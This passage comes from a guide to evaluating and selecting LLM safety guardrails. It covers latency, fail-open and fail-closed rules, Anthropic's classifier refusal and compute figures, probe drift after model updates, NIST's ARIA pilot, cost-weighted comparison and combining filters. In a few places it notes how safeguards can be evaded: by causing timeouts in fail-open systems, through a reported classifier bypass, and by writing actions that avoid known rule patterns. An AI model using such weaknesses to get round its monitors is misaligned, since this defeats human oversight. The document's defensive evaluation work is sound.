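### Delay, throughput and failure

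Users also notice how long a guardrail takes. The median delay describes a typical request, while the 95th percentile is the delay that 95% of requests stay within. Both matter because a few very slow checks can annoy users without raising the median.

The delay users notice also depends on whether the guardrail checks the input or the output. Suppose an LLM shows its first word after half a second and finishes its answer after ten seconds. An input filter that takes 50 milliseconds delays the first word by at most 50 milliseconds. An output filter that needs the full answer delays the first word by more than nine seconds. Some filters avoid this by checking the answer in small pieces as the LLM writes it, but users may then see part of an answer before the filter stops it.

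Published delays mean little without the test conditions. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, measured a guard model with 322 million parameters on a Huawei Ascend 910C, an AI chip, processing one message at a time:

| Configuration | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model on the AI chip | 21.53 ms | 21.77 ms | 23.44 ms |
| Simple classifier on an ordinary processor, with uncertain messages passed to the guard model | 39.47 ms | 41.63 ms | 76.25 ms |

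The two-stage version settled 123 of 130 messages without the AI chip, but it is slower for users because the simple classifier alone takes about 39 milliseconds. With so few messages, its 95th-percentile delay depends on the six or seven slowest. Chen also gives approximate delays for other designs, including 200 to 600 milliseconds for larger guard models that generate their verdicts as text.

Throughput is the number of messages a system can check per second. Chen's guard model can check 45.9 per second on one chip. A million messages a day averages 11.6 per second, but if peak traffic is five times the average, messages arrive at 58 per second and a queue builds up. Processing messages in batches raises throughput, but each message may have to wait for its batch to fill. Evaluators should therefore measure delay at the expected peak load.

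Some applications set a hard limit on delay. Dewangan and Msahli (2026), in *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, tested a pipeline for LLMs that summarise messages between vehicles and roadside equipment. They report an end-to-end delay within 118 milliseconds, against a budget of 150 that covers the pipeline's rules, classifier, LLM and final check. The data were simulated, so the result doesn't show how the pipeline would perform on a congested road network.

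Delays also add up in agents. If an agent waits for 20 independent checks in one task, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one will be slower than the 95th percentile. Operators should measure the added delay per task as well as per check.

Every guardrail also needs a rule for when it crashes or exceeds its time limit. A system that "fails open" lets the message through, and one that "fails closed" blocks it. Suppose 0.5% of checks time out in the million-message example. Failing open leaves 5,000 messages unchecked each day, and an attacker who learns how to cause a timeout can get any message through. Failing closed blocks about 5,000 harmless messages and raises the effective false positive rate from 1% to 1.5%. For a guardrail with a target false positive rate of 0.09%, timeouts would cause several times as many false positives as the classifier. An evaluator can test the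 rule by switching the guardrail off or slowing it down, and should count the resulting errors as ordinary misses and false positives.

### Refusal rates and computing cost in production

Few companies publish how often their guardrails intervene on real traffic. Anthropic has done so for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trains them on data generated from a written set of rules called a "constitution".

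The 2025 version added 23% to computing costs and had a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper on its successor. Anthropic's summary of the new system describes the 0.38% as an increase in refusals of harmless queries, which is different from a total refusal rate. When Anthropic introduced the 2025 version, it reported that the classifiers did not raise the refusal rate on its Free and Pro plans by a statistically significant amount.

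Cunningham and colleagues tested the successor in a "shadow deployment", in which a guardrail processes real traffic and records its verdicts without acting on them. Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, it flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team also gives production refusal rates for three other designs:

| System | Computing cost relative to the previous generation | Production queries refused |
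|---|---|---|
| Previous generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version, with a small classifier screening first | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe screening first | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the table, the final system refused 0.05% of queries, about a third fewer than the 0.073% refused by the team's own version of the previous generation. The headline comparison with 0.38% makes the improvement look larger. The final system refused slightly more queries than two of the intermediate designs, and its clearest advantage is that it uses less compute.

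The two-stage design, together with newer models and a more efficient pipeline, brought the cost down to 27.8%. Replacing the small first-stage classifier with a probe then cut it to 3.5%. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the LLM's activations, the internal numbers the LLM computes anyway while it writes. If the first stage costs c₁ per query, the second costs c₂, and the first passes a share e of queries to the second, the average cost is

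c₁ + e × c₂

In the two-stage version, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and passes on about 10% of queries, so the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the larger classifier's compute. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of queries, which lowers the average to 0.055, the eightfold reduction the team reports. Anthropic puts the total at about 1% additional compute.

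A flag rate limits how high the false positive rate can be, but it does not measure recall. If the system flags 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million, at most 500 are false alarms. If ten of those million queries were dangerous and the system caught them all, its precision would be only 2%. The evidence that the system stops dangerous requests comes from tests by people hired to attack it, not from production traffic.

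The table also shows that a threshold may produce a different refusal rate in deployment than on test data. Cunningham and colleagues set the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%, an almost twofold difference.

### What happens after a false positive

A refusal rate counts all false positives equally, but their effect on the user depends on what the system does next. Claude Fable 5, for example, has classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. At launch, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests, and Anthropic told the user about the switch. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to catch some harmless requests, and argued that an answer from Opus was a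 far better experience than a refusal.

The consequences now vary with the request and the customer's settings, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*:

| After a flag | When it applies | What a false positive costs |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker model answers | Default in Anthropic's apps, for most flagged requests | Possibly a worse answer; the conversation also stays on the weaker model until the user switches back |
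| The conversation pauses | The user has turned automatic switching off | The user has to edit the message or resend it to another model |
| The developer's software receives a stop notice | The developer has not set up a fallback | The task may fail, and for some categories the customer pays for the blocked request |
| The system blocks the request outright | The request seems to be trying to extract the model's reasoning | No answer |

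Rerouting can also mislead people who think they are using the stronger model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its safeguards refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus.

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries that the Constitutional Classifiers flagged, because a session can contain many queries. If every session had 20 queries and each query had the same independent chance of being flagged, a 5% session rate would correspond to about 0.26% of queries. Flags usually cluster in particular conversations, so the actual relationship between the two rates could be quite different. A session rate is still a sensible measure here, since one switch can affect the rest of the conversation.

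A fall in interventions can mean that a guardrail raises fewer false alarms or that it misses more harmful requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. To address the second possibility, Anthropic also checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research (research with both beneficial and dangerous applications).

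Changes in policy can look like gains in accuracy. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, and elsewhere in the same announcement says they intervene about 60% less often per session in Anthropic's coding tool. Part of the drop came from a decision to let the model search for software vulnerabilities. The new policy allows requests that the classifier correctly flagged under the old one, so the classifier would intervene less often even if it were no more accurate. An operator can separate the two effects by labelling the same sample of messages under both policies.

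Fixing one kind of miss can increase false positives. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that the company trained in response to a reported bypass of its safeguards. The classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Developers should therefore remeasure false positives on ordinary traffic after such a fix.

### Drift after an update

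A guardrail's error rates can change even if nobody modifies it. This can happen when users adopt new slang, a news event makes a rare topic common, or the developer updates the LLM that the guardrail monitors. LLM updates are especially likely to affect probes because probes read the LLM's activations.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (November 2026) measured how a guardrail probe's false positive rate changes when the underlying LLM is updated. They trained probes on one version of an LLM and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the LLM with a later version without changing the probes or thresholds. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 combinations of update and dataset, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in the other seven.

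The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions replaced the base version. ROC-AUC, which measures how well scores rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, fell by only 0.0058. Another update had the opposite effect, reducing the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught from 73.8% to 36.5%, while ROC-AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.973.

After an update, the scores can still rank prompts correctly even though the old threshold no longer works, because the update may shift all the scores together. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 1%. If every score rises by one standard deviation, the order of the prompts stays the same, but the threshold now flags 9% of the harmless ones. In the study, the spread of the scores often changed as well.

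A routine check of ranking quality would therefore have missed the problem. Shire and Kim applied published criteria based on ROC-AUC, which classed none of the 18 combinations as out of date. A much better test was to compare how many stored harmless prompts the probe flagged before and after the update. In a wider analysis of 156 cases across different layers of the LLMs, this test detected 94% of the large changes and correctly cleared 89% of the other cases.

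To correct the false positive rate after an update, an operator can run the stored harmless prompts through the updated LLM and move the threshold until the guardrail again flags 1% of them. In the nine combinations from the study's first phase, this brought the average false positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target without any new labels. Resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee the old recall. In the case with the largest rise, recall was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset, so the operator also needs labelled harmful prompts to measure the new recall.

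The worst results may overstate the risk for an established product. Eight of the ten large increases came from the first phase, in which almost every update turned a base model into an instruction-following one. Among nine updates that mostly started from instruction-following models, two caused large increases and one caused a large decrease. The phases also differed in how the LLM received the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference. Three of the later training steps changed the false positive rate by less than 10%, and a fourth cut it by about 22%.

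A separate guard model that reads only the user's message, not the LLM's activations, gives the same messages the same scores after an LLM update. The update may still affect an output filter, because the new LLM writes different answers. A hosted guardrail can also change whenever its vendor upgrades it.

Operators can detect changes in the guardrail by running it on a fixed set of stored messages every day or week, and changes in the traffic by reviewing fresh samples. If flags double overnight, users may be sending more harmful messages or the guardrail may be raising more false alarms, and the overall flag rate doesn't show which. With 5,000 stored harmless messages and a 1% false positive rate, the operator expects about 50 flags, so a jump to 100 would clearly indicate a change in the guardrail.

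### NIST's ARIA pilot

Operators can learn something about real use before launch by watching people try the system. NIST did this in a pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme, or ARIA. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe tests of seven applications from five organisations. Each test took place at one of three levels:

- **Model testing** used a fixed list of prompts.
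- **Red teaming** asked people to make the application break its rules.
- **Field testing** asked people to use the application for an ordinary task.

The tasks were harmless stand-ins for serious risks. In one, a chatbot had to discuss a television series without revealing spoilers, which represented private or dangerous information. In the others, it had to plan meals around dietary restrictions or give accurate travel advice.

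In NIST (2025), a "guardrail" is a rule about what the application may and may not reveal, so the pilot tested whole systems rather than separate filters. Its definition of a violation is still useful for evaluating filters. An application violates a guardrail if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content, so refusing everything is also a failure.

The same application could look quite different at each level. These example scores combine annotators' judgments with testers' own impressions where there were human testers. They run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk:

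| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel advice | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Application B scored worst in ordinary use, and application C scored worst on the fixed prompts. NIST warns against comparing the applications because each had a different task. Model testing used only five prompts for travel, three for television and eight for meals, so some of the variation between levels may come from the choice of prompts.

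Even people who read the full conversations could not always tell whether a guardrail had been violated. In the main set of annotations, they answered "yes" 185 times and "no" 445 times, and could not tell in another 111 cases. Reviewers of live traffic can expect similar uncertainty and need a label for it.

Field testing shows how ordinary users phrase requests and whether a safeguard gets in their way. It can't measure how often harmful requests occur in deployment, because the organisers choose the testers and assign their tasks. NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026 and describes it as an outline of the components they need.

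## Choosing a guardrail

Researchers disagree about which measure to use when choosing a guardrail. Harsh and colleagues rank guardrails by recall, while Young favours performance on unseen prompts. People who build guardrails for live services often agree on the highest false positive rate they can accept, then look for the highest recall within that limit.

### When each measure is the right one

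Recall alone is enough to compare guardrails if a flag does almost no harm, for instance because it only sends the message to a second, more careful check. It's also enough if all the candidates have about the same false positive rate. Otherwise, ranking by recall alone would give the top score to a filter that blocks every message.

Young's proposal mostly concerns which prompts to test on, so it is compatible with the other two approaches. Buyers should compare guardrails by their recall on the new prompts, not by how much their recall drops, especially if they expect people to try to get past the filter. The operator of a homework helper whose pupils rarely disguise their requests could give more weight to a sample of its own traffic.

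A false positive limit makes sense when false alarms use up something scarce, such as reviewers' time or users' patience. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guardrails for local language use, reports false positive rates because its team found in deployment that false alarms annoyed users and raised maintenance costs. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's test of its own prompt-injection detector, sets the limit at 1%, which it describes as roughly the rate above which people start to ignore or bypass a detector.

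But reviewers notice how many flags arrive and how many of them are right, and both depend on the base rate. Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues (2026), in *Partial VOROS*, a paper on choosing classifiers for hospital alarms, cite a survey of critical care doctors in South Korea. The median doctor wanted at least 28.5% of alarms to be genuine. A minimum precision like this translates into a false positive limit:

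highest false positive rate = recall × base rate × (1 − precision) / (precision × (1 − base rate))

If a guardrail has 80% recall and must match the doctors' 28.5% precision, its false positive rate can be at most 2.0% on a service where one message in 100 is harmful, and 0.2% where one in 1,000 is. A 1% limit would be strict enough for the first service but five times too high for the second.

The choice of threshold also depends on how many flags people can handle. Suppose the school publisher receives 10 harmful messages a day and its staff can read 100 flagged messages a day. At a low threshold, the filter flags 9 of the 10 harmful messages and 200 harmless ones. If staff read 100 of those 209 flags in no particular order, they will find about four harmful messages. At a higher threshold, the filter flags only 7 harmful messages but just 60 harmless ones, so staff can read all 67 flags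 and find all 7.

*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in services such as hospitals. In simulations based on sepsis alerts, up to 22.8% more patients who needed care received it with a model that had an AUC of 0.806 than with one that had an AUC of 0.826. Reading flags in order of score would reduce the problem for the publisher, if the guardrail returns scores.

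For most products, a sensible default is to compare guardrails by their recall at an agreed false positive limit, measured on new prompts that resemble the expected traffic. A buyer who can estimate the financial cost of both false positives and missed harmful prompts can compare guardrails by those costs instead.

### Narrowing the field

The buyer can immediately rule out a guardrail, however well it scores, if its licence forbids the intended use, it doesn't support the users' language, or it takes too long. Chen, for example, gives a typical delay limit of under 50 milliseconds for filters that run before the LLM starts its answer.

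This step should also include category floors, such as 90% recall on self-harm. A guardrail with an adjustable threshold should fail a floor only if no threshold within the false positive limit meets it. Otherwise the buyer may reject a good detector because of its default threshold.

The next step is to rule out guardrails that are dominated by another. One guardrail dominates another if it has higher recall and a lower false positive rate, which makes it preferable however the two kinds of error are weighted. The false positive rates derived from Harsh and colleagues' tables allow this comparison for their fourteen models. Nemotron dominates WildGuard, MD-Judge, EthicalEye and PoliteGuard. DynaGuard dominates DuoGuard, and gpt-oss-safeguard dominates MetaHateBERT. Removing the six dominated models leaves eight to choose from.

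The buyer should check whether one guardrail dominates another on the categories the product needs. MD-Judge's overall false positive rate is only 0.2 percentage points above Nemotron's, and MD-Judge caught more items than Nemotron in five of the eight categories, including violence, self-harm and threats. A service that cares about those five and tolerates swearing could easily reject MD-Judge, the better model for its needs, by looking only at the totals.

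Dominance can also change with the test data. In Ray's experiments, Llama Guard 3 8B was competitive with general-purpose LLMs used as judges on a curated set of tool calls, but some of those judges dominated it on instructions injected into material that agents read.

### Setting the thresholds

The remaining candidates need comparable thresholds. The evaluator runs each guardrail on a validation set of harmless messages and chooses the lowest threshold that keeps false positives within the limit. Keeping that threshold unchanged, the evaluator then runs the guardrail on a separate test set and reports its recall and false positive rate.

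In their comparisons with competitors, Goehausen and Sousa set their detector's threshold to match each competitor's published false positive rate, using the same rows they then scored. They acknowledge that this slightly overstates their results. Their main result uses one threshold for all 16 datasets.

The threshold also needs the same margin for chance as the publisher's criterion. If the limit is 1% and the test uses 1,000 harmless messages, the guardrail can flag at most 4 of them, rather than 10, to give 95% confidence that its true false-positive rate is within the limit.

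*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applied this kind of calculation to probes that monitor agents. One of its tests had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to support even a 10% limit on false alarms, so Gao set no threshold for it. In another test, thresholds intended for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data, which suggests that the validation cases didn't represent the test cases well. One probe in the same test had an AUC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 harmful cases at the threshold for a 5% limit.

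One threshold may not suit every source of text. A score of 0.6 might be rare among harmless messages that users type but common among harmless security bulletins that an agent retrieves. Goehausen and Sousa check for this by finding the threshold that each dataset would need to reach the same false positive rate. If those thresholds differ widely, a single threshold is too strict for some sources and too loose for others. Software that tracks whether text came from a user or a web page can apply a separate threshold to each.

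Categories can also have separate thresholds if the guardrail returns a score for each. Their false alarms add up, so four categories with a 1% limit each could together flag as many as 4% of harmless messages. It's better to set one overall limit and divide it among the categories. If 10 more false alarms a day would catch either two more self-harm messages or one more insult, the publisher would lower the self-harm threshold first.

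A product may also need different thresholds for different customers. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a guard model that lets an agent's action proceed, asks the user to confirm it, or refuses it. Adjusting one threshold changes which actions need confirmation without changing which ones the model refuses. A hospital records system could therefore require confirmation for most changes, and a personal notes app could let them through, without retraining the model.

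### Putting a price on the errors

A false positive limit doesn't settle whether a few more catches are worth a few more false alarms. The expected cost per message does:

cost = base rate × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate × cost of a false alarm

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the choice, so it's convenient to count in false alarms. If one message in 100 is harmful and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, Nemotron's cost per message is

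0.01 × 0.2275 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.3121 = 0.54

Here are the costs for several choices, using the rates from the fourteen-model study:

| Choice | A miss costs 20 false alarms | A miss costs 100 | A miss costs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 0.20 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.23 | 0.66 | 1.75 |
| Nemotron | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Qwen Guard | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Block everything | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

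Two guardrails cost the same when the price of a miss, in false alarms, equals

(1 − base rate) / base rate × difference in false positive rate / difference in recall

For Qwen Guard and Nemotron, this is 99 × 0.1488 / 0.0672, or about 219. Repeating the calculation for every pair gives the cheapest choice at each price:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest choice at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|
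| Below 26 | No guardrail |
| 26 to 56 | ShieldGemma |
| 56 to 60 | DynaGuard |
| 60 to 71 | Granite Guardian |
| 71 to 219 | Nemotron |
| 219 to 333 | Qwen Guard |
| Above 333 | Block everything |

Harsh and colleagues' recommendation of Qwen Guard is therefore right, at this base rate and on these labels, only if missing a harmful message is between about 219 and 333 times as bad as raising a false alarm. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, the range becomes about 2,200 to 3,400 times.

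GuardReasoner, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard are never the best choice, however false positives are weighed against missed harmful items, although no single model beats any of them on both measures. For example, sending a random 89% of messages to DynaGuard and the rest to ShieldGemma would match GuardReasoner's false positive rate but catch 64% of the harmful items instead of 51%.

These thresholds are too high for ordinary traffic because so many of the study's harmless items are borderline. If only the items scoring below 0.3 for toxicity count as harmless, a guardrail becomes worth using when a miss is as bad as about 8 false alarms instead of 26. The threshold at which Qwen Guard overtakes Nemotron stays close to 230 because the gap between their false positive rates hardly changes, but it could shift a lot on real chat messages. If every guardrail's false positive rate were a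 tenth of the derived figure, Qwen Guard would be the best choice when a miss is as bad as about 22 to 590 false alarms. A buyer should repeat the calculation with rates from their own traffic.

The harm from a miss also depends on the LLM. If the LLM refuses three-quarters of the harmful messages that get past the guardrail, a harmful request that succeeds has to be four times as bad to justify the same choice of guardrail. To justify choosing Qwen Guard over Nemotron, it would have to be as bad as about 877 false alarms instead of 219.

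Every threshold implies a judgment about how many false alarms are as bad as one missed suicide message, even if nobody has calculated the number. An exact number is hard to justify, but the buyer needs only a range. If the plausible range is 80 to 200 false alarms per miss, Nemotron has the lowest weighted total of misses and false alarms throughout, so the exact number doesn't affect the choice. When misses in different categories have very different consequences, the buyer can weight each category separately and add up the results.

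Computing costs usually matter less than errors. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) estimates that a simple classifier costs $0.17 per million requests and a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters costs just under $14. The most expensive of three models in *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of filters for attacks on websites, costs about $168 per million. If each false alarm takes ten cents' worth of someone's time, a 1% false positive rate costs about $990 per million messages.

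### How a category floor changes the choice

If a buyer requires at least 70% recall on threats, only Qwen Guard qualifies in Harsh and colleagues' results, with 72.6%. MD-Judge reaches 67.6% and Nemotron 61.2%. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, replacing Nemotron with Qwen Guard to meet the requirement raises the expected loss per message from the equivalent of 0.54 false alarms to 0.62, a difference of about 80,000 false alarms over a million messages. With a 60% minimum, Nemotron would still qualify and would still have the lowest expected loss.

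A floor for a category is justified when misses there are much worse than average, since a single weight for all misses would understate their harm. The evidence behind this floor is weak because the models received only half of the sentence for many of the "threats". The buyer should relabel a sample before using this number to eliminate thirteen guardrails.

Other minimum recall requirements do little to narrow the choice. For example, eight of the fourteen models caught at least 90% of the self-harm items, including ShieldGemma, which ranks eleventh on overall recall.

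### Combining guardrails

A buyer can also use two guardrails together. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes three rules for combining medical tests that also apply to guardrails. The system can flag a message if either guardrail flags it, flag it only if both do, or run the second guardrail only when the first is uncertain.

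The formulas for the first two rules are simple if the guardrails' errors are independent, as Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, show. With miss rates m₁ and m₂ and false positive rates f₁ and f₂:

| Rule | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if either flags | m₁ × m₂ | f₁ + f₂ − f₁ × f₂ |
| Flag only if both flag | m₁ + m₂ − m₁ × m₂ | f₁ × f₂ |

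The first rule reduces misses and adds false alarms, and the second does the reverse. But errors are often correlated, because a message that confuses one guardrail tends to confuse others. Suppose guardrail A has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, and guardrail B has 80% and 1%:

| How far the errors overlap | Either flags: recall, false positives | Both flag: recall, false positives |
|---|---|---|
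| Independent | 98.0%, 2.98% | 72.0%, 0.02% |
| Correlation of 0.4 | 93.2%, 2.42% | 76.8%, 0.58% |
| As much as possible | 90.0%, 2.00% | 80.0%, 1.00% |

If one guardrail catches everything the other does, using both is no better than using that one alone. With a correlation of 0.4, the either-flags rule adds 3.2 points to A's recall instead of 8. The evaluator should compare this result with A alone at a threshold that gives the same 2.42% false positive rate. If A then catches 94%, there is no reason to pay for B.

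Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different guardrails miss the same actions, using 560 agent actions that should be blocked. Two LLM judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%. A set of 174 pattern-matching rules missed 13.4% alone. Combined with one of the judges, it missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors. Rules and LLMs seem to fail on different actions, although Yang's tests couldn't establish that their errors are fully independent.

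A guardrail's own accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds to other guardrails. Yang took each possible trio from four judges and tried adding either the rules or the fourth judge. When escalations to a person counted as misses, the rules caught 86 actions that the trios had missed and the fourth judge caught 22, although both had solo miss rates between 13% and 14%. Adding a package of rules for cloud services cut the rules' solo miss rate by a fifth but caught no more of the actions that the trios had missed.

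These results probably overstate how well the rules work. Their developers had tuned them on one of Yang's three collections of actions and patched them after seeing another. On the third, the rules missed 53% of the actions they should have caught. Nobody in the study was trying to evade the rules either, and an attacker who knows the patterns can write actions that don't match them.

With three or more guardrails, the system can also require a minimum number of votes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models votes from 28 language models and finds that correlated errors can change which minimum has the lowest expected cost. When errors are positively correlated, adding voters also can't reduce the error rate to zero.

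### Sending difficult messages to a second guardrail

If the rule is that both guardrails must flag a message, the second needs to check only the messages the first has flagged. In the example, at a 1% base rate, guardrail A would send 2.9% of messages to B, and the final verdicts would be the same as if B checked every message.

The third rule gives the first guardrail more power, because it can block or pass a message alone when it is confident. Suppose a cheap filter handles messages as follows, and a costlier model judges the uncertain ones:

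| | Filter blocks | Filter passes | Filter is uncertain | Costlier model flags, among uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 60% | 5% | 35% | 90% |
| Harmless messages | 0.5% | 94.5% | 5% | 10% |

Recall is 60% + 0.35 × 90%, or 91.5%, and the false positive rate is 0.5% + 0.05 × 10%, or 1%. The costlier model processes about 5% of the traffic. Recall can't exceed 95% even if that model is perfect, because it never receives the harmful messages that the cheap filter passes with high confidence.

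A guardrail with a strong second stage can still miss many attacks if its first stage is weak. *Escalate or Close* tested a model that caught 99% of one kind of web attack when used alone. The paper then added a lightweight first-stage filter, which had no examples of that attack in its training data and forwarded only the most suspicious 20% of traffic to the model. At a false positive rate of about 5% for the whole system, detection fell to 79% with one trained filter and to 19% with a simpler one. A filter trained only on harmless traffic kept detection at 97%, but it cut detection of recent exploits from 98% to 73%.

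The width of the uncertain band needs tuning on unfamiliar prompts as well as familiar ones, because familiar prompts alone may not show the benefit of a wider band. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tripling the margin that defines the band barely changed F1 on familiar jailbreaks (0.911 to 0.912) but raised it from 0.478 to 0.573 on unfamiliar ones, where the average delay rose by only 3.5 milliseconds.

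However, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) pairs low-compute probes with LLM classifiers and reports that, past a certain point, sending more messages to the LLM increases the error rate. This can happen when the probe is right about some messages that the LLM gets wrong. The error bars overlap for most settings, so the exact best point is uncertain.

Referrals can also save little if there are too many of them. When Faulkner and colleagues used a predictor to screen Qwen3Guard's decisions, they could accept only about 36% without a second check at a 10% error rate, so nearly two-thirds would need to be referred.

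### What the selection record should state

Another team can check the choice only if the buyer writes down how they made it. Gao proposes a record with eight fields for monitors of agents: the target, the information available, which cases count as the same, the timing, the unit that an alarm interrupts, the comparator, the calibration and the cost. For a guardrail, the buyer can adapt them like this:

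| Entry | What the publisher might record for its violence filter |
|---|---|
| Target | The dated violence rules, with the rulings on borderline messages |
| Position and information | The pupil's message and earlier conversation, before the LLM answers |
| Unit | One message; a flag blocks it and alerts a member of staff |
| Configuration | Guardrail version, prompt template, policy text and thresholds |
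| Output rules | What happens to middle labels, unreadable outputs and timeouts |
| Data | Sources and dates of the validation and test messages, and how the team kept rewordings of one message out of both sets |
| Threshold rule | Flag no more than 12 of 1,000 harmless validation messages, for 95% confidence in the 2% ceiling |
| Results | All four cells of the confusion matrix for each category, on the test set |
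| Costs | The assumed range for the base rate and the price of a miss, and the share of missed messages that the LLM refuses |
| Rejected options | Each candidate, the step that eliminated it, and the result with no guardrail |
| Review date | A fixed date, or earlier if the guardrail, the LLM or the policy changes |

Yang's study shows why the configuration and output rules need so much detail. For one judge, the provider ran 50 of the 112 batches on a different model version from the one Yang had requested, and the version recorded with each call was the only evidence of 36 of those substitutions. Another judge often returned "review" instead of a decision. Its miss rate was 1.4% if "review" counted as a catch and 9.8% if it didn't, and that scoring choice reversed five of the study's conclusions.

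The publisher should also keep every guardrail's score and verdict on every test message. Another team that disagrees about how much a miss should count, or what "review" should mean, can then recalculate the ranking without rerunning the guardrails.
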